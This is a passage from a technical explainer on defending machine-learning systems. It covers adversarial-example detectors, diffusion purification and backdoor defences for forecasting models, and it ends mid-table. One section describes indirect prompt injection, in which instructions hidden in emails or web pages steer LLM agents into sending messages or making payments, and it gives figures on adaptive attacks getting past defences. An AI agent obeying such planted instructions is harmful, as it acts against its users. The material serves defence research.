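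Adversarial changes are often finely tuned, so slightly simplifying the input can destroy their effect, while a genuine input usually keeps its label. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this idea in *Feature Squeezing* to build a detector for adversarial images.

1. Run the classifier on the image and save the class probabilities.
2. Make simplified copies, for example one with fewer brightness levels and one in which each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood.
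3. Run the classifier on each copy and add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold.

If $g$ gives the probabilities and $s_k$ is the $k$-th simplification, the score is

$$\max_k \; \|g(x) - g(s_k(x))\|_1,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog". If a simplified copy gets 85% and 15%, the score is 0.1. If it gets 20% and 80%, the score is 1.4, which is above the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. They chose thresholds using only clean images, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of them.

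The detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4.9% and 8.3% of clean images. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the examples from one of the oldest attacks, which takes a single large step. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack's larger changes survive the simplification.

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that gets the same wrong label before and after simplification. *Adversarial Example Defenses* introduced such an attack. When Xu and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, it worked for 68% of them, but it could change the pixels by any amount and often made the digits unrecognisable. With the changes clipped to a common limit, it worked at most 1% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, because searching without a limit and clipping the changes afterwards may miss stronger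 attacks within the limit. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

Other detectors check the network's internal features. The defender records the features of clean inputs at each layer, and treats a new input as suspicious if its features differ from those of clean inputs with the same label. For example, a picture of a cat that has been altered so that the model labels it "dog" might still resemble other cats in the early layers. *TED++* (2025) uses layer-by-layer checks to find backdoor triggers, and notes that its predecessor, TED, was originally tested against only four attacks. An attacker can try to evade these detectors by searching for inputs whose internal features look normal. Early detectors failed largely because, as Carlini and Wagner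 found, the properties they checked for were not inherent in adversarial examples.

### A label that refuses to change

A backdoor's trigger has to work on many different inputs, so a defender can test for one by altering the input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the model's label changes. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 gets various labels when blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but the same 8 with the trigger, a small square in the corner, is labelled "7" every time.

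STRIP blends the input with $N$ clean images chosen at random and computes the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and one split 99% to 1% has an entropy of about 0.08. STRIP flags the input if $H$ is too low. This formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, not whether the labels differ between blends. If the classifier confidently labelled four blends of a clean image as 5, 3, 0 and 7, the entropy would be close to zero and STRIP would wrongly flag the image. Classifiers are usually unsure about blended photographs, so the formula works well on them. Clean CIFAR-10 images had an average entropy of about 1, but clean digits averaged only about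 0.2, which leaves less room for a threshold.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, STRIP caught every triggered image in the tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but missed 1.85% of the digits carrying the square trigger. On traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can miss a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. They planted one that worked on 98% of images from seven classes but on fewer than 20% from two others. Blending an image that contains such a trigger with one from another class may stop the trigger from working, so the prediction becomes as uncertain as it would be for a clean image.

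Tests in 2026 gave very uneven results:

- In speaker recognition, *STEP* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of sounds added to a recording.
- For models that choose actions from camera frames, *When the World Lies* (2026) reports perfect separation for a patch in the picture. For a trigger added to the existing pixel values, STRIP ranked a triggered frame as more suspicious than a clean one only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing internal features instead of actions restored perfect separation. It was also faster, whereas the original version was too slow for real-time control.
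- For AI agents that operate a computer screen, *IDEA* (2026) found that STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers, with false alarms on 1.1% of clean steps. It caught at most 16.9% of any other kind.

Added triggers were easy for STRIP to detect in speech but hard to detect in control tasks, so a defender can't predict how well STRIP will work from the type of trigger alone.

Some systems also try to remove the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes one called TRIM (unrelated to trimmed regression), which looks for suspicious regions of an image and neutralises them. On CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of an ordinary trigger from 97% to 3%. When the attacker generated a different pattern for every image, the rate fell from 98% to 16%.

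### Why a robust detector would be surprising

Detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to giving the right answer in spite of it than it sounds. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose a system classifies demand from one meter reading and either gives an answer or raises an alarm. The true reading is 500 megawatts, and the system correctly answers "normal". It is robust to changes of up to 8 megawatts, so for any reading from 492 to 508 it either answers "normal" or raises an alarm. An attacker changes the reading to 504, and the system raises an alarm.

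To get an answer anyway, the defender tries every reading within 4 megawatts of 504 until the system accepts one. The system will accept at least one, because the true value of 500 is in this range. Every reading in the range is within 8 megawatts of the true value, so if the system accepts it, the answer must be "normal". The defender therefore gets the right answer despite a change of 4 megawatts, without knowing the true reading.

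The search makes this classifier useless in practice. Each of the 24 readings could be off by a whole number of megawatts, up to 4 in either direction, which gives $9^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$, combinations. Checking a million a second would take about 2.5 billion years. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and all the extra computing happens at prediction time. Tramèr knew of no way to use that much computing at prediction time to make a classifier robust, and argues that we should be as suspicious of a strong claim for a detector as of the equivalent claim for a classifier.

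Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, including feature squeezing, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Proven results, by contrast, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier covered 39% of CIFAR-10 images for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector covered 37% at 8/255.

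The theorem also holds when the attacker is limited to altering a certain number of readings. A detector robust to six false readings could be turned into a slow classifier robust to three. The theorem doesn't apply to patches on a picture, because the usual way of measuring them is not a true distance. It also doesn't rule out useful detectors for backdoors, where the attacker has to commit to a trigger during training.

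### Most alarms are false

Even a detector that works as advertised can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Take one that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and suppose that one input in 10,000 is attacked. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 9,999. The chance that any one alarm is real is

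$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

With feature squeezing's figures for CIFAR-10, only about one alarm in 580 would be real. Xu and colleagues warn that a high false-alarm rate would make a detector useless for many security tasks. For half the alarms to be real, the first detector could flag at most about one clean input in 10,500.

A second check on the flagged inputs can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Readings from an unusual heatwave could set off both checks, and an attacker who knew about both could try to evade them together.

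The calculation also assumes attacks are spread thinly over time. If half the inputs are attacked during one hour, about 99% of that hour's alarms are real. A sudden cluster of alarms can therefore be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, unless the weather or a software fault explains it. Detectors may also give warning before an attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of adversarial examples that had failed to fool the classifier.

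### Adding noise and taking it away

Purification cleans every input and so doesn't have to decide which ones are suspicious. The best-known version uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced it under the name DiffPure. The defender first adds noise to the image $x$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

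Here $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a$ sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the result goes to an ordinary classifier. With $a = 0.9$ and brightness running from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attack with the usual budget changes each value by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise masks it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that there must be enough noise to remove the attack, but not so much that it destroys the content of the picture.

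DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their adaptive attacks used an approximate gradient, because computing the exact one through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Later testers computed the exact gradient by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed, which takes longer but uses less memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), *ADBM* (2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) all used this method.

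| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2022 | Approximate | 70.64% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024 | Exact | 55.96% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | about 46% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, one purification per image | Exact | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, average of 50 purifications | Exact | 42.75% |

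On 100 ImageNet images, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy with one classifier, for which DiffPure's developers had reported 40.93%.

Leaving a defence out of the gradient can make it look much more robust than it is. When Du and colleagues left out the purification, as the adaptive attack on rounding left out the rounding, DiffPure appeared to keep 86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar attack with the exact gradient reduced this to 42%. The shortcut is less accurate for DiffPure because its dozens of denoising steps change the gradient a great deal, whereas rounding barely changes a reading.

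Randomness causes another problem, because different draws of noise can give different answers. Suppose an altered image fools the system on 20% of draws. A test that tries it once will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests understate this risk. Averaging many purifications removes most of this variation but requires running a slow defence many times.

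Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks work by steering the purifier, itself a neural network, so that its "cleaned" images come out adversarial. *TARO* (2026) lists standard diffusion purifiers at 0.0% robust accuracy under a test from *DiffBreak* that uses smooth, low-frequency changes. Newer purifiers do better.

*TARO* also reports 88.56% robust accuracy for its own purifier under a more conventional attack. This probably reflects a weak test, because the attack took only 20 steps and approximated the gradient. The figure is also far above the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained model, and close to what people can probably achieve on attacked images. The same caution applies to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), in which a detector decides how to purify each recording, because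 its adaptive test included the detector but left the purification out of the gradient.

DiffPure's remaining 43% accuracy is much better than the near-zero accuracy of an undefended classifier under attack, and DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier. But adversarial training gives more robustness than DiffPure and needs far less computation at prediction time.

### When the input is text

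A language model acting as an agent reads web pages, emails and files, and can send messages or make payments. Someone who controls one of those texts can hide instructions in it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the untrusted text in the same input and may follow instructions from either.

A filter tries to recognise malicious instructions in outside text and remove them before the model reads it. Another approach trains the model to treat outside text as data, but ordinary language, unlike a database query, has no grammar that firmly separates commands from content. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects results for two defences of this second type, StruQ and SecAlign. In the results originally reported for both, almost no attacks succeeded.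 Adaptive attacks later succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against StruQ and 46% to 88% against SecAlign, depending on the benchmark. Repeated attempts also help attackers. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred.

Limits enforced in software restrict what the model can do in case it is fooled. If the user asked for an email to one colleague, a separate program can block messages to anybody else. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 existing defences with a new one, which takes such limits from the user's request and also watches for unusually long runs of actions. The table shows selected results from two of the paper's four benchmarks. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it goes.

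| Defence | Type | DTap: attacks that succeed | DTap: tasks done without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 38.1% | 80.0% | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| DataSentinel | Filter | 21.6% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| CaMeL | Software limits | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
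| Progent | Software limits | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| RATION | Software limits | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

On DTap, DataSentinel reduced both successful attacks and completed tasks by 44%. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also prevented the agent from finishing any task. RATION did best overall, though its developers ran the comparison, and the agents used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, which are no longer the strongest models.

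These attacks were not designed to defeat RATION. In one field of DTap, attacks optimised against RATION raised the success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly by tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools. When Du, Chaudhari and colleagues restored trusted descriptions and ran the optimised attacks again, at most 1.2% succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used only one hand-written attack template and consider this a single small data point. Software limits look like the most promising of the three approaches, but few independent researchers have seriously tried to break them.

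### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to reject the input. RATION blocks any action that breaks a limit in the user's request. When an agent has merely taken more actions than usual, RATION holds the next action and prompts the agent to reconsider. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that an interactive system could ask the user instead.

A utility needs a forecast every hour, so it can't just reject suspect inputs. It can try to repair individual sensor readings, which has its own difficulties, or fall back on a cruder forecast that doesn't use the suspect data, such as the load at the same hour last week. Falling back can be worthwhile even if almost every alarm is false. Suppose the cruder forecast costs an extra \$200 and prevents a loss of \$100,000 if the attack is real. With a 0.94% chance that the alarm is real, ignoring it costs \$940 on average, so the utility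 should fall back whenever doing so costs less than that.

It makes sense to have a person check only a few alarms. At five minutes each, the 240 false alarms a day from the utility's 1,000 meters would take 20 hours to check. The utility could reserve human checks for clusters of alarms and for forecasts that would lead to an expensive decision, such as starting another power station.

The fallback also needs testing as part of the defence, because an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose with any absurd reading. If the fallback is last week's load, an attacker can do this on the first day of a heatwave and leave the utility with a load forecast based on mild weather.

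## How can a forecasting model be protected from poisoned history?

Researchers designed most poisoning defences for classifiers, and several of the assumptions behind them fail in forecasting. A defence for a spam filter can compare each email with others of its class, but a forecasting model predicts numbers, so there are no classes to compare within. An attacker may also alter only a few of a network's meters, leaving most readings in a poisoned window genuine.

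Training windows also overlap, which is why one false reading ended up in 48 of the utility's windows. Each further altered step in a row adds one more window. With a history of $L$ steps and a target of $H$, an altered interval of $k$ steps therefore enters

$$k + L + H - 1$$

windows. With a history, a target and an altered interval of 12 steps each, that makes 35. In the usual test set-up, false intervals start at 3% of the steps in the training data. If they were evenly spaced, they would start about 33 steps apart, and with 12 altered steps each they would reach every window. A filter that deleted every affected window would delete the whole archive.

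### Robust regression for electricity loads

Power engineers were studying poisoned historical data before anyone had planted a backdoor in a forecasting model. In their usual test attack, described in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), they choose some percentage of past loads at random and raise or lower them by a set percentage. Raised loads make the utility overestimate demand and pay for power it doesn't need, while lowered loads can lead to blackouts. In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) found that common load forecasting models became much less accurate as the attacks grew. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that forecasts of retail sales, airline demand and stock prices are vulnerable too.

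The next step was to try regressions that outliers affect less. *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) compares three and reports that the best was L1 regression, an old method that minimises the absolute loss and so forecasts a median.

Predicting the median of past loads instead of the mean can limit the effect of false readings. Suppose the archive has 100 readings from similar hours, and an attacker raises 40 of them by 30%. The mean is then about 12% too high. If the false readings all lie above the true ones, the median is roughly the 50th lowest of the 60 true readings. That forecast is still too high, but it is a load that really occurs in such hours. If the attacker alters more than half the readings, the median is a false reading. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, instead weighted each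 past observation by its estimated importance.

These methods suit false readings scattered at random. A backdoor's false readings follow a pattern, which the forecaster can learn even with a robust loss. When Obioma and colleagues trained forecasters with the L1 loss, backdoors worked about as well as with the usual loss.

### Why thirteen defences did not carry over

*BACKTIME* (2024) introduced the attack that has become the standard test case for backdoors in forecasting. The attacker uses a private forecaster to train a network that designs triggers to suit each place in the series. At each chosen time, the attack writes a trigger into some of the channels (30% by default) and overwrites the readings that follow with a fixed shape, such as a cone, starting from the last true level.

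In *TIMEGUARD* (May 2026), Nguyen, Liang and colleagues adapted thirteen defences from classification and tested them against BackTime and other attacks. Their main dataset, PEMS03, has readings from 358 Californian traffic sensors every five minutes, so a 12-step forecast covers an hour. They report the mean absolute error (MAE) on clean inputs and a triggered MAE, which is the average distance between the forecast for an input containing the trigger and the pattern the attacker wanted, so a higher triggered MAE is better for the defender.

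The triggered MAE can mislead, because a defence that simply ruins the forecaster will also move its forecasts away from the attacker's pattern. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "false win". A defence called ESTI, for example, raised the triggered MAE from 14.2 to 15.9, but it also raised the clean MAE from 17.6 to 19.2. They therefore combine the two errors in a Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating, or FDER:

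$$\text{FDER} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right]$$

$P_0$ and $P$ are the triggered MAE before and after the defence, and $C_0$ and $C$ are the clean MAE. A defence that changes neither error scores 0.5, and so does one that doubles both. Nguyen and colleagues' new defence, TimeGuard, raised the triggered MAE from 14.201 to 39.303 and the clean MAE from 17.607 to 18.048. The two terms are 0.639 and 0.024, which gives an FDER of about 0.81.

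The table shows results for PEMS03 under BackTime, averaged over three kinds of forecaster. (The FDER column averages the three separate scores, so it can differ a little from what the average errors would give.)

| Defence | Needs trusted data? | Clean MAE | Triggered MAE | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.607 | 14.201 | – |
| Spectral signatures | No | 18.666 | 15.245 | 0.539 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | No | 18.761 | 14.481 | 0.509 |
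| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.686 | 19.736 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Yes | 18.967 | 22.397 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.048 | 39.303 | 0.808 |

PDB performed best of the thirteen defences tested. It plants the defender's own backdoor in the model and activates it at every prediction. In the test, PDB had trusted data and also the length of the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Nguyen and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. One is that genuine channels dilute the signal from altered ones. Suppose a window covers 100 meters, and a filter gives ordinary meters a suspicion score of about 1 and altered meters about 5. If the attacker altered one meter, the window's average score is 1.04, which looks normal. Spectral signatures and other methods that judge whole windows have this problem. Detectors that check inputs at prediction time, such as STRIP, did little better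 than guessing.

The other reason is that the training loss stops distinguishing poisoned data from clean data. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on a network learning the poison much faster than the rest of the data, but in these forecasters, the losses on poisoned and clean windows became almost the same within the first few passes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many windows contain only part of a trigger or its target, which makes them hard to predict.

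### Training on a growing pool of trusted segments

TimeGuard evaluates each segment separately, where a segment is one channel's history and target within one window. If an attacker alters one sensor for an hour, the forecaster can still learn from the other 357 sensors in the same windows.

1. Train a second model for ten passes to work backwards in time and reconstruct each history from its target. In each channel, select the 20% of segments that it reconstructs best. A backdoor links the trigger to the pattern that follows, but the attacker has no need to make the pattern predict the trigger.
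2. Measure how much each segment resembles its nearest neighbours in the same channel, giving most weight to the readings around the point where history meets target. Select the 20% that resemble their neighbours least, since poisoned segments tend to look alike.
3. Put the segments that pass both tests into a trusted pool, and train the forecaster on this pool for ten passes.
4. Train for another 90 passes while the pool grows from 20% to 50% of the segments. At each update, shortlist the segments that look least like those outside the pool, and admit the ones with the lowest loss.

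With 10,000 segments in a channel and a pool due to hold 4,000, step 4 might shortlist the 5,000 most distinctive segments and admit the 4,000 of these that the forecaster predicts best. (This reverses the usual logic of filtering, which discards the records least like the rest.)

Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they judged whole windows instead of separate channels, the FDER under BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.507, so the defence achieved almost nothing. When they admitted segments on loss alone in step 4, the FDER fell to 0.586. Without the two tests that choose the first pool, it was still 0.799, so those tests seem to contribute little.

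They support the similarity test with a theorem about a simplified forecaster, which predicts a weighted average of the targets that followed similar histories. The theorem bounds the distance between a triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern, and the bound shrinks as the poisoned histories become more alike. This shows that similarity among the poisoned histories can be enough for an attack to succeed, but it doesn't prove that an attack with varied histories must fail.

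TimeGuard's developers did test it against varied poison, using an adaptive attack that penalised similarity between poisoned segments and made the trigger easier to reconstruct from the target. The attack became slightly weaker, and TimeGuard's FDER fell from 0.81 to 0.74. That is encouraging, but it is only one attack, and the developers designed it themselves.

TimeGuard did less well on readings from electricity transformers. Under BackTime, the triggered MAE rose only from 0.805 to 1.443, while the clean MAE rose by 14%. The FDER was 0.652, almost the same as PDB's 0.648. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could imitate a common pattern, such as a steady rise. TimeGuard would then have to discard a lot of ordinary data or keep some of the poison.

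### What the attacker cannot vary away

SafeTime, which Obioma and colleagues introduced in November 2026, looks for false targets and replaces them before training. It is based on what an attacker must put into the data for a backdoor to work.

A forecaster trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the targets that follow similar histories. Suppose the load after a certain kind of history would average 500 megawatts, and the attacker wants a forecast of 400 whenever that history contains the trigger. The attacker can plant targets of 340, 400 and 460, but they have to average 400. If they averaged 500, the forecaster would predict 500 and there would be no backdoor. Obioma and colleagues prove that for histories $X$ containing the trigger,

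$$f^*(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid X],$$

where $f^*$ is the best possible forecaster for the poisoned data, $Y_0$ is the future that would have followed naturally and $\Delta$ is the attacker's change to it.

The attacker can vary the trigger and the individual targets, but can't remove the average change without removing the backdoor. Planting more examples makes the change easier for the model to learn, but easier for a defender to find. The equation is exact only for squared error and a perfect fit. With absolute error, the attacker has to shift the median instead of the mean.

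The defender still doesn't know which histories contain the trigger, or what would have followed them. SafeTime therefore looks for moments when one or more channels moved unusually for the time of day, and measures how strongly the same shape recurs at those moments. It then repeats the measurement at the same times on other days, for 200 random choices of days, and subtracts the average from the original result.

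If traffic rises at eight every morning, the difference between days at that time is close to zero. A planted cone mostly appears where the attacker put it. In BackTime's poisoned traffic data, the false targets within a channel correlated perfectly with one another, while clean segments at the same times on other days had a typical correlation of about zero. Electricity use repeats more, so the comparison is harder there. SafeTime also subtracts whatever the unsuspected channels can explain and tests whether the pattern remains.

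SafeTime then replaces every training target in a flagged channel $c$ with an estimate from the unflagged channels at the same moment:

$$\hat{x}_{c,t} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j\ \text{unflagged}} \beta_j\, x_{j,t}$$

The weights $\beta$ come from a regression that leaves out the suspicious stretches, while the histories stay unchanged. If a substation's archive contains a zigzag followed by a false drop in load, the forecaster is now trained on the zigzag followed by an ordinary load. It therefore learns not to associate the zigzag with a drop, and the defender doesn't have to find the trigger.

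### How much of the backdoor remains

Obioma and colleagues count a triggered forecast as a success for the attacker if it is closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true future. Because some forecasts meet this test by chance, the researchers subtract the model's success rate without the trigger from its success rate with the trigger. The difference is the **implanted effect**. For BackTime, it averaged 0.644 (0.795 − 0.151) over five datasets and six kinds of forecaster, and SafeTime reduced it to 0.013.

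The last column of the table covers TDBA, an attack in which the false pattern starts after a random delay.

| Forecaster | BackTime: success rate | BackTime: implanted effect | BackTime: change in clean MAE | TDBA: implanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.5% | 0.644 | – | 0.185 |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 0.181 | +3.9% | 0.211 |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 0.013 | −8.0% | 0.030 |
| Trained on clean data | 23.0% | 0.115 | −10.7% | 0.207 |

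Forecasters trained on clean data also react to the triggers, so not all of the 0.644 comes from poisoning. TDBA's poison seems to add nothing to that reaction. SafeTime's figures are lower than those for clean training because relabelling gives the forecaster many examples in which ordinary values follow a trigger.

SafeTime's advantage over TimeGuard varies a lot between datasets. On the three traffic datasets, the BackTime attack succeeded 16% to 20% of the time against SafeTime and 20% to 24% against TimeGuard. On weather data, the rates were 11% and 69%. Obioma and colleagues ran TimeGuard from its official code, but they were comparing it with their own method, SafeTime, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test.

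The weather results also show a weakness in the FDER. With one forecaster, TimeGuard raised the triggered MAE about ninefold, yet 65% of the triggered forecasts were still closer to the attacker's pattern than to the truth. A few very large errors can raise an average that much, so the FDER may be high even when the backdoor usually works.

### When SafeTime's assumptions fail

SafeTime assumes that deviations recur, that only a minority of channels are attacked, and that channels can predict one another. To test the first assumption, Obioma and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker the algorithm, its settings and the exact series. The attacker could run SafeTime on each candidate poison and then vary the false targets in any channel it flagged. SafeTime found 351 of the 352 attacked channels. The attacks' implanted effect was at least 0.606 before the defence and at most 0.015 after it.

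The channel SafeTime missed was in the electricity data. When the attacker restored the other 95 attacked channels to their true values and manipulated only this one, the implanted effect was 0.565 without SafeTime and 0.559 with it. Obioma and colleagues point out that the attacker has to give up 95 of 96 channels to do this. But that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to distort one substation's forecast, as long as SafeTime misses that substation.

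SafeTime had mixed results against other attacks on single channels. It flagged the poisoned channel in all 15 cases in one set of tests, but missed a traffic sensor with few false intervals and a small trigger. That backdoor was weak, with an implanted effect of 0.135. Poison with no common timing across channels was also harder to find, and SafeTime flagged between 51 and 88 of 107 channels. These backdoors barely worked even without a defence. The main adaptive search covered only 70 candidate poisons, so a more determined attacker might do better.

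The second assumption matters because SafeTime compares each channel with the others and rebuilds the ones it flags from the rest. When BackTime attacked half the channels, SafeTime still detected nearly all the attacked channels in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and forecaster. In the other combination, which used electricity data, it detected only one of the 160 attacked channels and left an implanted effect of 0.949, while TimeGuard left 0.007. TimeGuard doesn't need most channels to be clean, and Nguyen and colleagues report an FDER of 0.748 even with every channel poisoned.

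An attacker can also tamper with the channels that SafeTime uses for rebuilding. Obioma and colleagues added faint copies of the false pattern to the most influential unflagged channels. This raised the attack's success rate from 6.9% to at most 12.8%, so the defence remained fairly effective.

The third assumption held for the traffic and electricity data, where the other channels typically explained 93% to 98% of the variation in a channel. The weather data has only 21 channels, and for four of these the others explained less than half of the variation. A utility with hundreds of similar substations could probably reconstruct a flagged substation's data quite accurately, but a utility with a single meter couldn't use SafeTime at all.

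False flags are also most harmful when there are few channels. On unpoisoned data, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 channels, but eight of those were among the 21 weather channels. Replacing the targets of those eight channels raised the clean MAE on the weather data by 4.4% on average, and by 37% for one kind of forecaster. After another attack on the weather data, SafeTime flagged all six attacked channels and nine clean ones, so those fifteen channels had to be rebuilt from the remaining six. The clean MAE tripled, from 10.12 to 30.34.

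SafeTime could also flag genuine behaviour. For example, a factory that starts its furnaces on irregular days would produce the same shape in one substation's load each time, with nothing similar at that hour on other days. The utility should therefore check what SafeTime flags before retraining the model.

Nearly all of these results are for forecasts 12 steps ahead. *BadTime* (2025) describes backdoors in forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly loads. At 720 steps, a false interval of 12 steps would enter the targets of 731 windows. Nguyen and colleagues consider BadTime's attacker less realistic because it controls the whole training process and every channel. But long forecasts are common in practice, and Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime only at 12 steps.

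## How can a forecast be protected from false readings as they arrive?

A utility can take weeks to examine a suspect archive, but it has almost no time to check live readings. At noon, the forecaster reads the last 24 hours of data, some of which may be false, and has to predict the load for the next few hours. The utility has to act on that forecast before it can compare it with the true loads.

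Suppose the load will be 550 megawatts, but false readings push the forecast down to 500. The utility buys 500 megawatts in advance at \$50 per megawatt-hour and must buy the other 50 at the last minute for \$200, which costs an extra \$7,500 for that hour. If the readings pushed the forecast up to 600 instead, the utility might sell the surplus back at \$20 and lose \$1,500. An attacker who wants to do financial damage would therefore push the forecast down. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, warn that forecasts distorted in this way can lead to wrong market orders and unnecessary power cuts for customers.

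A few false readings can be enough. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked forecasts of household electricity use and raised the error by a factor of up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of the time steps. (They measured the error only at the steps they attacked.)

### Training on attacked histories

An attacker can also spoil a meter's forecast without altering that meter's readings, so a check on those readings would find nothing wrong. A model that forecasts several meters together uses each one to help predict the others, so false readings from one meter can distort the forecasts for the rest. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked the forecast for one of ten electricity series without changing that series. Altering one of the other nine raised the forecast's error by 20%, and altering five raised it by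 102%.

Adversarial training works much the same way for forecasters as for classifiers, except that the model trains on manipulated past readings instead of manipulated images. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) reports that adversarial training resisted attacks on traffic forecasts. TRADES can't be applied directly, because it compares class probabilities and a forecaster doesn't predict classes.

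A defender with hundreds of sensors also has to choose which ones to attack during training. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, found that always attacking the best-connected sensors protected the forecaster less well than picking new ones at random at each step. Contrary to their expectation, attacking 80% of the sensors made training unstable and gave worse forecasts than attacking 10%. Their method trains a second network to pick the sensors whose alteration would do the most damage. Because the choice keeps changing, the forecaster tends to lose its resistance to earlier attacks, so they also train it to imitate an earlier version of itself.

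Liu, Park and colleagues trained their forecaster against a network that generates random attacks on a few series at a time. They compared this with two simpler defences. The first adds random noise to the training histories. The second does the same and also applies randomised smoothing, which pools the forecasts from many noisy copies of the incoming history. Their forecasters predict a range of likely values, so the table gives a loss (lower is better) that penalises ranges for missing the true value. The attacker alters, on average, at most the stated number of series.

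| Data | Series altered | No defence | Noise in training | Noise in training, plus smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
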